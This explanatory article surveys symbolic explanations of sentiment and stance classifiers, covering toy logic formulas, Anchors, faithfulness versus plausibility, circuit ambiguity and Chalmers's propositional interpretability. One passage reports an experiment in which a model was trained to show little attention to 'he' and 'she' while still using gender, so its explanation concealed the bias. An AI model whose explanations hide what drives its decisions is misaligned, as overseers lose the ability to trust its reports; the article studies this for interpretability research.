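# Symbolic explanations of sentiment and stance classifiers: can they make a model's reasoning checkable?

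## What do sentiment and stance classifiers do, and what does a symbolic explanation of one look like?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text positive or negative, often with a third label for neutral. A stance classifier takes a text and a target, such as a politician, a policy or a claim, and labels the author as in favour of the target, against it or neither. Companies use sentiment classifiers to sort product reviews, and political scientists have used both kinds to measure opinion across more posts than anyone could read.

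Most current sentiment and stance classifiers are neural networks. They convert the text into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers many times and output a label, but nobody can tell from the numbers why the classifier produced that label. A symbolic explanation expresses the reason in discrete units with defined meanings: a few decisive words, some if-then rules, or propositions and arguments drawn from the text. The explanation may be faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the classifier reached its output, or it may only sound convincing. Explaining why a classifier gave a label also requires knowing what the label means, and researchers have often been careless about this.

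### Tone and position

*Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) treats "sentiment" as an umbrella term. It most often refers to valence, meaning whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, but researchers also use it for an attitude towards a particular target or for the writer's emotional state. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines sentiment and stance more precisely. Sentiment is positive or negative emotional valence, and stance is how an individual would answer a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false.

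The sentiment of a text can easily differ from its stance. Burnham's example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a joyful tone but a hostile stance towards Trump. A text can also express a stance with no tone. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" might come from an enthusiast or from a dejected progressive who thinks Biden is the least bad option, and the reader can't tell which from the words.

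Measuring sentiment towards the target instead of the tone of the whole text would not fully solve the problem, because the Biden sentence expresses no feeling at all. In *Stance Detection on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2020) give another counterexample, the tweet "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which they read as negative in sentiment towards Clinton but supportive in stance. Their example is more debatable, since the sadness is about the loss and not about Clinton.

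The two tasks also take different inputs. In Aldayel and Magdy's notation, sentiment can be a function of the text alone, Sentiment(T), whereas stance always needs a target G. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) give the example of the tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!", which counts as "favour" when the target is the legalization of abortion. When the target is the pro-life movement, the correct label for the same tweet is "against". The target doesn't have to appear in the text. A tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate never mentions Donald Trump, yet a reader can infer that its author is probably against Trump. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, count such indirect inference among the main differences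 between the tasks.

Most studies of how often sentiment and stance differ rely on a dataset that Mohammad and colleagues built for SemEval-2016, a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same texts. It holds more than 4,000 tweets about five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. Crowd workers labelled each tweet for stance, and a few months later workers labelled the same tweets for sentiment without seeing the target. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, found that over 56% of the supportive tweets were negative in tone. The figure was 54% in a second set of 6,324 replies they collected on other controversial topics. For example, a tweet that calls climate change the biggest terror threat in the world is negative in tone but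 supports the view that climate change is a real concern.

In their later survey, Aldayel and Magdy report a Cramér's V of 0.12 between the two sets of SemEval labels, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). They take this as a strong sign of independence, which slightly overstates the result, since 0.12 still indicates a weak association. The SemEval topics are also ones that people argue about angrily. The labels would probably agree more closely in product reviews, where the tone is usually about the product.

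Still, inferring stance from sentiment produces many errors in practice. Mohammad and colleagues considered a hypothetical system that was given the correct sentiment of every tweet. For each target, the system treated positive sentiment as either "favour" or "against", whichever scored better. They scored it by F-score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's "favour" and "against" labels that are correct with the share of the true ones it finds.

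| System | F-score, averaged over targets | F-score, all tweets pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stance for each target | 40.1 | 65.2 |
| Perfect sentiment labels | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Simple classifier using word and character sequences | 58.0 | 69.0 |

Even with perfect knowledge of a tweet's tone, predicting stance from tone scores lower on the pooled measure than always guessing the majority stance. In an explanation, "excited" is therefore a good reason to call the tweet about Trump positive, but no reason to call its author a supporter.

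### How a text becomes a label

The oldest method is to look up each word's score in a list and add the scores. *Stay Tuned*, a 2025 paper on both tasks, compares this lexicon method with two newer ones: fine-tuned language models and generative models that receive a description of the task.

A fine-tuned classifier usually has the transformer design. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into every token's vector some information from the others, so that "good" after "not" ends up with different numbers from "good" alone. Developers first train the network on a great deal of general text, then fine-tune it, which means that they go on adjusting its weights on examples with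 known labels. Burnham suggests at least 1,000 to 2,000 examples. At the top, a final layer takes one vector h that stands for the whole text and computes a score for each label c:

score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

Here w(c) and b(c) are numbers fixed in training. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program reports the label with the highest one. Each score is only a weighted sum, much like in the old lexicon method, but it adds up hundreds of quantities with no agreed meaning instead of words. A stance classifier must also take the target into account, and most work on the SemEval tweets did this by training a separate model for each target.

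A prompted language model needs no label layer. The user writes an instruction, such as "Say whether the author supports, opposes or is neutral towards Trump", and puts the tweet after it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The user reads that answer as the label. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general move from models built for one task towards large models that people prompt or fine-tune for many.

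A prompted model relies on an instruction instead of training examples, so the instruction's wording is effectively part of the classifier. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B with three prompts: one asked for stance, one for emotional valence, and one simply for "sentiment". The sentiment labels mostly followed the valence labels. A researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinion could expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time, even if the model made no other errors. Newer models have since replaced these three and may interpret "sentiment" differently, but the word is still ambiguous, so an explanation of a "positive" label from a prompted model is incomplete without the prompt.

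### A classifier small enough to write out

Real classifiers are too large to understand all at once, so a small example helps. Suppose a program checks film reviews for three words. It adds 3 if the review contains "superb", adds 2 if it contains "fun" and subtracts 2 if it contains "thin". If the sum is above 0, it outputs "positive", and otherwise "negative". Each word is either present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs.

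| superb | fun | thin | Sum | Label | superb, or (fun and not thin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | negative | false |
| no | no | yes | −2 | negative | false |
| no | yes | no | 2 | positive | true |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | negative | false |
| yes | no | no | 3 | positive | true |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | positive | true |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | positive | true |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | positive | true |

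The last column uses propositional logic, in which a proposition is a single variable that is true or false. Here "superb" is short for "the review contains the word superb". "Not" reverses a proposition's truth value. "And" makes a compound that is true when both parts are true, and "or" makes one that is true when at least one part is true. The formula "superb, or (fun and not thin)" is true on exactly the five inputs that the program labels positive.

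"Superb" outweighs "thin" by 3 to 2, so any review containing "superb" comes out positive. Without "superb", only "fun" can make the sum positive, and "thin" cancels it exactly.

A formula like this, an "or" of "and" clauses, is in disjunctive normal form. (A clause can be a single proposition, such as "superb" here.) The form is popular because people can read each clause directly as an if-then rule: if "superb", then positive; if "fun" and not "thin", then positive. If neither rule applies, the answer is negative.

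The same method works on classifiers that look much more numerical. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that estimates the probability of pregnancy from three yes-or-no medical tests and answers "yes" when the probability is at least 0.90. It also has eight possible inputs, and a small decision graph with no probabilities makes the same decision on every one. Any classifier with finitely many possible inputs has an equivalent formula, which can be built by writing a clause for each positive row of its table. But a formula built this way can be too long to explain anything, because a table covering the presence or absence of just twenty words has more than a million rows.

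The toy classifies film reviews poorly. Mohammad points out that the emotional import of a sentence is not simply the sum of its words' associations, and gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off." The toy would correctly label that sentence negative, but only because it labels any text negative if it finds none of its three words. It would also label a review positive for saying that the film was "not superb".

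### Four forms of symbolic explanation

The simplest symbolic explanation is a set of words that decides the label. For a review that calls a film superb and its plot thin, the toy classifier's decisive set is just "superb". *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) describes a network that picks out such sets for its own labels on IMDB film reviews. For one negative review, the set included "don't" and "off", and the label stayed negative when a blank mask replaced every word outside the set. Sets that had to preserve the label when random words replaced the rest were larger on average. So whether a word is decisive depends on which changes to the rest of the text are considered.

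A word's effect can also depend on the words around it, which a list of single words may hide. For example, "not" counts towards a positive label in "not bad" and a negative one in "not good". The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining classifiers, uses this case to motivate Anchors, a method that gives explanations as if-then rules, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, then positive".

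Put several rules in order, let the first one that applies decide, and the result is a rule list. One for the toy would run:

1. If "superb", then positive.
2. Otherwise, if "thin", then negative.
3. Otherwise, if "fun", then positive.
4. Otherwise, negative.

The order of the rules matters. If the first two were swapped, a review calling a film superb but thin would be classified as negative. But a reader may not need the whole list to understand one decision. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of a rule list with four features. When the first feature is fixed at 0 and the fourth at 2, four inputs are possible and all get the same prediction, so those two values are enough to explain it.

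Rules about words still leave out who did what to whom, which a predicate with arguments can record. The predicate names an action or relation and its arguments name the participants, so "John wears a mask" becomes wear(John, mask). *From Stance to Concern* (Mather, Dorr and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation to represent stances. It represents "I believe masks do not protect me" as the proposition protect(masks), with a belief type PROTECT and a negative stance towards masks. Because the negation is outside the proposition, someone who trusts masks and someone who doesn't can be shown as disagreeing about the same proposition.

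A headline from the 2017 French election about the fear that Jean-Luc Mélenchon could ruin the economy is represented as ruin(jean-luc melenchon, economy). This representation has a belief strength of 2.5, on a scale from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true), and a sentiment of −1, the most negative value possible. A set of decisive words could contain "Mélenchon", "ruin" and "economy" without showing which of the two ruined the other.

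The remaining form is a tree of arguments, with "argument" in its everyday sense. The root is a claim, such as "this review is positive". Other arguments support or attack it, and these may have supporters and attackers of their own. For example, "it was fun" supports the root, and "only for the first ten minutes" attacks "it was fun". In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), each argument has a numerical strength. The root's total is its base score plus the scaled strengths of its supporters, minus the scaled strengths of its attackers. The claim is accepted if the total is above 0.

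The toy example fits this pattern. The root has a base score of 0, "superb" supports it with strength 3, "fun" supports it with strength 2, and "thin" attacks it with strength 2. A review containing all three words scores 0 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The paper also measures how many supporters a user has to see before the prediction makes sense against all the attackers. In the toy example, "superb" is enough on its own (3 − 2 = 1), but "fun" is not (2 − 2 = 0). Real texts can need more. For one group of predictions in the paper's tests, covering 80% of the examples took four to six supporting arguments.

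### One decision or all of them, afterwards or built in

Any of these forms can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global one describes the classifier over all its inputs. The toy classifier's formula is global. One could give it as the explanation for every positive review, but Darwiche calls such an answer trivial because it is the same for every input in the class. He therefore requires the reason for a single decision to use only facts that are true of that input. For a review with "superb" and "thin" but not "fun", the reason is "superb". For one with "fun" alone, it is "fun and not thin", which includes the absence of a word.

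Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is produced for a model that reaches its output without using that explanation. In an explanation by construction, the system computes its label from the symbolic structure. Mather and colleagues' system mostly explains by construction, since it derives the stance from the proposition and from word lists. However, it uses a neural network to find the predicate and its arguments in the sentence, and that network is as opaque as any other. The network in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* is harder to categorize. It is trained to give a set of words along with each label, which is much faster than running a method like Anchors afterwards, but it does not compute the label from that set.

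The toy example shows that a classifier's inputs and outputs reveal little about whether a formula explains it post hoc or by construction. The formula is a post-hoc explanation of the program that adds up weights, because that program never evaluates an "or" or a "not". A second programmer could write a classifier that checks the formula directly and does no arithmetic, and the same formula would explain that classifier by construction. The two programs agree on all eight inputs, so no experiment with reviews and labels could tell them apart, but reading the code would, because only the first program contains the numbers 3, 2 and −2.

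## What makes an explanation a faithful account and not a rationalisation?

You can find out how the toy classifier works by reading its code, but not how a neural network does. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a review negative usually has to rely on an explanation, which can agree with common sense and still be wrong about how the network chose the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A rationalisation is plausible without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses nearly the same definitions. But they leave open what counts as a "reasoning process" in a program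 that multiplies numbers, and Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field has no standard answer.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme examples to show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could understand it. In the second example, a researcher could ask people which words would decide the label for them and present their answers as the explanation of the model. People would find that explanation perfectly plausible, but it would not be based on the model at all.

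Rationalisations can also hide faults. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she", but it still used gender in its predictions. A user who took the attention weights as the explanation would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

### Why agreement with human-marked words is not evidence

A popular check compares the words in an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. This comparison doesn't involve the model, so it can't show whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a review reads "The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us twice", and both the annotators and the explanation pick out "cold" and "forgot". A method that simply picks out unpleasant words would match the annotators equally well, even if the classifier had relied on "waiter" instead, a word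 that might occur mostly in complaints.

Jacovi and Goldberg give two further reasons to keep human judgement out of the test. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they wouldn't need one. An explanation should also work for the model's mistakes, whereas human annotations show what should have led to the correct label.

A mismatch with human annotations is just as hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues point out that if an explanation of a sentiment classifier names "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great", either the explanation is wrong or the classifier really does rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), models trained to recognize arguments tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of how arguments are built. A faithful explanation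 of such a model would list topic words and agree poorly with human annotations, so a researcher who chose explanation methods by that agreement would tend to choose ones that concealed the problem. Sun found that, for explanations made of paired phrases, agreement with human annotations traded off against one of the numerical measures of faithfulness.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to its reasoning.

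### Faithful to what degree?

Researchers have often treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and refuted one method after another with a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and will diverge from it on some inputs. They propose a graded standard, by which a method could be judged faithful enough to be useful. The grade might depend on the task, so a method could be acceptable for film reviews but not for question answering. It might also depend on the input, so a method could be reliable for some groups of similar texts but not for others.

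This is sensible, but they leave others to define the scale, and their argument is clearer about reasoning than about outputs. The formula for the toy classifier, "superb, or (fun and not thin)", omits all three weights but still gives the right label for every possible review. This omission is a flaw only if the formula is supposed to describe how the program arrives at its labels. It makes little sense to ask how faithful an explanation is before deciding what it is meant to describe.

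### Four claims, each stronger than the last

Someone who explains a positive label by saying "because it contains 'superb'" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The explanation leads to the label that the model gave this text | It leads to a different label |
| Prediction | The explanation gives the model's label across a stated set of inputs | The labels differ on more of those inputs than the claim allows |
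| Causation | The factors it names make a difference to the label | An experimenter changes only those factors, and the label does not respond as the explanation implies |
| Mechanism | The steps in the explanation correspond to steps inside the model | No internal state plays the role of a step, or changing that state has the wrong effect |

Fit is worth very little. "Positive, because the review is longer than three words" fits any positive review of four words or more.

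Requiring an explanation to predict the model's labels does constrain it, but how much depends on the inputs used to test it. The rule "positive if 'superb', otherwise negative" agrees with the toy classifier on seven of its eight inputs and fails only when "fun" appears without the other two words. If all eight inputs were equally common, the rule's fidelity, meaning the share of inputs on which it gives the model's label, would be 7/8. In a collection where most reviews contained "fun" but neither of the other two words, the same rule would be wrong most of the time.

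A word can predict a program's output without causing it. Suppose that in a collection of reviews, "masterpiece" appears in every review that contains "superb" and in no others. "Positive if 'masterpiece'" would then predict exactly as well as the rule about "superb", but deleting "masterpiece" wouldn't change the output, because the program doesn't check for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between rungs of a ladder. The lowest rung is observing that A goes with B, the second is the effect of changing A, and the third is what would have happened in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next.

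They think researchers often break this rule, and sentiment shows why it is easy to break. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no amount of such data will separate a classifier's response to one from its response to the other. Words are easier to test than concepts, since an experimenter can delete a word and run the classifier again. But deleting a word that matters doesn't always change the label. If a review also contains "fun" and not "thin", deleting "superb" leaves the toy classifier's label positive, as the formula implies.

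### The same labels from a different mechanism

The toy formula passes every causal test that uses reviews, whichever of the three words an experimenter adds or removes. But it is wrong about the mechanism, because the program adds weights.

The difference shows when the program changes. If the weight of "thin" goes from −2 to −4, the score of a review with "superb" and "thin" drops from 3 − 2 = 1 to 3 − 4 = −1, and its label changes from positive to negative. The other seven labels stay the same. The formula still gives "positive" for that review, and it can't represent the change because no part of it stands for the weight of "thin". The new program happens to match a quite different formula, which is true when at least two of "superb", "fun" and "not thin" are true.

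A smaller change would not have altered any label, because the labels stay the same for any weight of "thin" above −3, up to and including −2. Anyone can calculate this range from the weights, but not from the formula.

One could fairly object that a program with a new weight is a new classifier, so its behaviour is no evidence about the old one. Another test leaves the weights alone and checks whether the formula's intermediate step, "fun and not thin", has a counterpart in the program. The program as written adds the weight for "superb" first, then "fun", then "thin", so none of its running totals depends on "fun" and "thin" alone, and the step has no counterpart.

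But suppose the programmer had put "superb" last. The running total after "fun" and "thin" would then be above 0 exactly when "fun and not thin" is true. If an experimenter copied that total from one review into the calculation for another, the label would always match the formula's prediction. By this test, the formula describes the steps of the reordered program, even though that program also only adds. A claim about mechanism therefore has to state which internal changes it should hold under. Here the formula still holds when totals are copied between reviews, but not when a weight is rewritten.

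Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways.

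They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network, in 159 different ways altogether. When they repeated the experiment on other small networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of interpretations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, so the problem may be less severe in networks with less spare capacity. It also seems to occur in larger models, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

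Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit can have several correct descriptions, some more detailed than others. For example, "it adds up evidence" and "it adds 3, then 2, then −2" can both be correct. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found is more serious, because they fixed the aim and the kind of simplification and still found interpretations that contradicted one another.

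Experiments on outputs alone may not show how a network computes its answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that passes signals along a chain. At the delay at which the researchers read the output, both respond identically to every input, so no number of these trials can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

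These results undermine the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many tests of faithfulness. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption with the example of sorting algorithms. One program can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and another by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Their outputs are always the same, but it would be odd to demand the same explanation for both.

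### Is a description of the function enough?

Some people would make that demand. The principle of implementation invariance, which Lyu and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper, requires identical explanations for models that give equal outputs on all inputs. This is reasonable, because a person who wants to know how the toy classifier will treat a review doesn't need the numbers 3, 2 and −2. The formula is enough to work out any label, and it is easier to read. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply to their own results, which is that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations would do so too.

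This reply is hard to fault for the toy classifier, because someone can check all eight inputs, but nobody can check every possible restaurant review. When a formula for a real classifier has been right on the reviews tested, its user is trusting that it will be right on the rest. Knowing the mechanism is one of the better reasons for that trust. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue against judging explanations only by their practical success, because success on today's tests doesn't show when it will carry over to new conditions.

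Developers also change their models, so they may need to know how a model works internally as well as what function it computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simple class of networks, that networks computing the same function can differ in their internal representations and in their sensitivity to noise. These differences matter to an engineer who wants to decode the internal states or expects noise, but not to someone who only reads the outputs. A description of the function may therefore be enough for the user of a fixed classifier, provided nobody presents it as a description of the mechanism.

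### Chalmers's case for beliefs, goals and credences

The reasons so far have been words, but people rarely give words as reasons. If asked why a restaurant review is negative, most would say that the reviewer disliked the food. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are relations to propositions. For example, a person can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or have a credence of 0.5 that it is, meaning they consider it 50% likely.

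His main argument is that anything less leaves out distinctions that matter. A list of active concepts is not enough, since a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions is not enough either, since a system that represents members of some group being denied loans might believe that this happens or might have it as a goal. Restaurant reviews also show the problem with listing concepts, since "disliked" and "food" both appear in "I disliked the waiter, but the food was fine", although the reviewer did not dislike the food.

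Chalmers aims for thought logging, a system that would list another system's most relevant attitudes as they change over time. Reason logging would add links from each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it. Mechanism logging would add a record of the internal mechanisms responsible. For a review, a reason log might link the judgement that the review is negative to the judgement that the reviewer disliked the food. A mechanism log would add which neurons and layers produced each judgement. Chalmers expects reason logs to help ordinary users and mechanism logs to help scientists.

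A link in a reason log is a demanding causal claim because the cause is a state inside the model, not a word in the text. Even so, it leaves much of the mechanism unspecified. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which is why Chalmers would restrict the log to active or significant attitudes. One network might store "p or q" and look it up, while another stores p and derives "p or q" when needed. Both would have the same list of beliefs, but they could behave differently after someone edited p.

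Chalmers considers a long list of objections:

- AI systems may have no minds and therefore no beliefs. He replies that one can define generalized attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.
- Belief and desire may be crude categories, and AI psychology may be unlike ours. He accepts that researchers may have to replace the familiar categories with better ones, but doubts that they can do without anything resembling goals and models of the world.
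- An algorithmic description could predict everything the system does. He agrees that it will often predict better. In his view it would still be hard for people to understand, would miss generalizations and would not tell them why the system acted.
- What a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings as well as its internal structure. An interpreter could then include facts about the environment, or settle for the part of the content that depends on internal states alone.
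- Current models are unreliable. So are people, he answers, and a model whose answer changes with the prompt may simply lack a stable belief on that question.

The reply about minds works partly by setting a low standard for having attitudes. If a thermostat meets it, the difficult question is which attitudes a system has. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) presses this question with an old argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. If so, there would be no single correct log to recover, and the contents of any log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, whereas Chalmers allows all the computational facts. These should rule out many candidates, but the 159 successful mappings in one tiny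 network suggest that more than one may remain.

### What it would take to hold a reason

A classifier might label the review "Lovely room, kind staff, and I left half my plate" negative, with the explanation that the reviewer disliked the food. For this to be the classifier's reason, and not just a good reason for the label, something inside the classifier has to represent that proposition. According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a state its content appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both.

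The information condition would require an internal state that is active when reviewers disliked the food, however they put it, and inactive when they didn't. It should respond to "I left half my plate" and "the fish was raw in the middle", but not to a review by someone who disliked only the waiter. The state must also represent as true the proposition that the reviewer disliked the food, so "I was sure I would dislike the food", which mentions that proposition without asserting it, should not be enough to activate it. The state should also be capable of error. For example, if it became active at "I disliked how quickly the food was gone", the classifier would have misread the review.

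A faithful explanation must also cite information that the network uses, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its decision. The toy classifier's final total is 2 or 5 exactly when "fun and not thin" is true, so an observer could read that proposition off the total, but the program only checks whether the total is above 0. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) makes the same point about information that researchers decode from language models, and describes how to test whether a model uses it. In one study, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states damaged its ability to match verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that the model had been using it. The corresponding test here would be to suppress the state for "disliked the food" and check whether the label moves towards positive.

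Researchers have met some of these conditions in small artificial settings. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello. When the internal pattern for a black tile on a square was changed to the one for a white tile, the network's moves changed to suit the white tile. In another study, researchers extracted propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from a model's internal states by finding the name and the country, then testing whether the model had bound them together. The same approach might find dislike(reviewer, food), but this would be harder to validate because nobody has a complete record of reviewers' actual opinions of the food.

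*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositional view of belief, on which believing something is having a suitable set of dispositions, for example to behave in certain ways. Adopting this view could avoid the need to examine a model's internal states. It suits a prompted language model, which can answer further questions, such as whether the reviewer would order the same dish again. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier can only output a label, and it gives the same label whether the reviewer disliked the food or the service. Its outputs could hardly show which of these reasons it held, so the evidence would have to come from its internal states.

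## Can it be proved that a few words were enough for the label?

To say that a few words were enough for a label is to claim that the label would stay the same if only the other words changed. One way to test this is to change the other words many times and run the classifier on each variant. This works on any classifier but can miss exceptions. Proving that no permitted change would alter the label rules out exceptions, but it takes so much computation that researchers have mostly produced such proofs for small networks.

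### Anchors: testing a rule on sampled variants

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the best-known sampling method. An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the label. To find one for a given review, a program generates variants of the review and estimates two quantities:

- Precision is the share of variants containing the anchor words that get the same label as the original review.
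- Coverage is the share of variants that contain the anchor words when the program hasn't forced them to stay.

The aim is to find the anchor with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. The whole review is always an anchor with a precision of 1, but it applies to hardly any other text.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. In each round the program compares the candidate rules, drawing more variants for the top two until it can determine which is better. It keeps the ten best candidates, because the word that looks best at first may not belong to the best anchor. A candidate qualifies once the sampling shows with 95% confidence that its precision is high enough. In the original experiments the search took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation.

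Borderline predictions can need long anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues show an example from an income dataset, where a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. The anchor listed nine of the twelve facts about him, so it applied to few other people.

The result also depends on how the program generates the variants. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report that the released code uses a simpler method by default, in which each word outside the anchor has a 50% chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". Anyone who uses the default settings is therefore testing a different claim from the one in the original paper.

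The default code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage, since short anchors tend to apply more widely. For a restaurant review that praised the food and called the service "not bad", the code chose "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. These four words appeared together in 12% of the reviews in the dataset.

Lopardo and colleagues then worked out mathematically which words an exhaustive version of the search would choose. They assumed a classifier that receives only word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more. Suppose it labels a review positive exactly when both "very" and "good" occur. For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. But if "very" occurs five times, it drops out of the anchor. With "good" held fixed, the label changes only if the coin flips remove all five copies of "very", which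 has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. "Good" alone then has a precision of about 97%, which is high enough to pass. With four copies the probability is about 6%, so "very" has to stay in the anchor. The released program mostly behaved this way over 100 runs. The classifier requires "very" for a positive label in both cases, so the word drops out only because of how the search samples.

The results are more reassuring for classifiers that add up weighted words. The exhaustive search picks only words that push towards the label, starting with those whose weight multiplied by rarity is greatest. The released program followed this order only partly. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the words expected from this order, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. For a logistic model, which adds up weighted words, this overlap averaged 0.69 on restaurant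 reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. It rose to 0.82 and 0.59 on predictions where the model's confidence was below 75%.

When a classifier is very confident, many short sets of words pass the threshold, and the program picks one of them more or less at random. The chosen set, called an anchor, may be highly precise, but the words left out of it didn't necessarily matter less. Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple neural networks, with the score's sensitivity to each word in place of the word's weight.

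### Replacing samples with a proof

At a precision of 0.95, one variant in twenty may get a different label. An abductive explanation allows no exceptions. It is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the label however the other facts change within a stated range, and removing any fact from the set would lose that guarantee. The name comes from abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome back to something that would account for it. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. Many computer scientists call it a sufficient reason, though some use that name for any set with the guarantee, even one with unnecessary facts. A set with the guarantee always exists, because the whole text is one.

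The stated range of changes is the perturbation set, and the answer can depend on it entirely. Take the toy classifier and the review "thin but superb and fun", which scores −2 + 3 + 2 = 3. Suppose that content words may only disappear. If "superb" stays, there are four variants:

- with "thin" and "fun", the sum is 3
- with "fun" only, it is 5
- with "thin" only, it is 1
- with neither, it is 3

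All four sums are positive, so {superb} is sufficient. If "fun" stays instead, the sums are 3, 5, 2 and 0. The variant with "thin" but not "superb" has the sum of 0, so its label is negative. If all four variants are equally likely, {fun} has a precision of 3/4.

Now suppose any content word outside the set may also be replaced by "awful", and the classifier subtracts 4 from the score of any review containing "awful". The set {superb} is no longer sufficient, because "thin but superb and awful" scores −2 + 3 − 4 = −3. Holding "fun" fixed as well restores the guarantee, because only "thin" can then change and the lowest possible score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1.

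| Words held fixed | Precision, deletion only | Lowest sum, deletion only | Lowest sum, "awful" also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | −2 | −6 |
| thin | 1/2 | −2 | −6 |
| fun | 3/4 | 0 | −4 |
| superb | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| thin, fun | 1/2 | 0 | −4 |
| thin, superb | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| superb, fun | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| thin, superb, fun | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A set is sufficient when its lowest sum is above 0. The smallest sufficient set is {superb} under deletion and {superb, fun} when "awful" is allowed. Both results are correct, so the claim that "superb" was enough is incomplete without a statement of which changes it covers.

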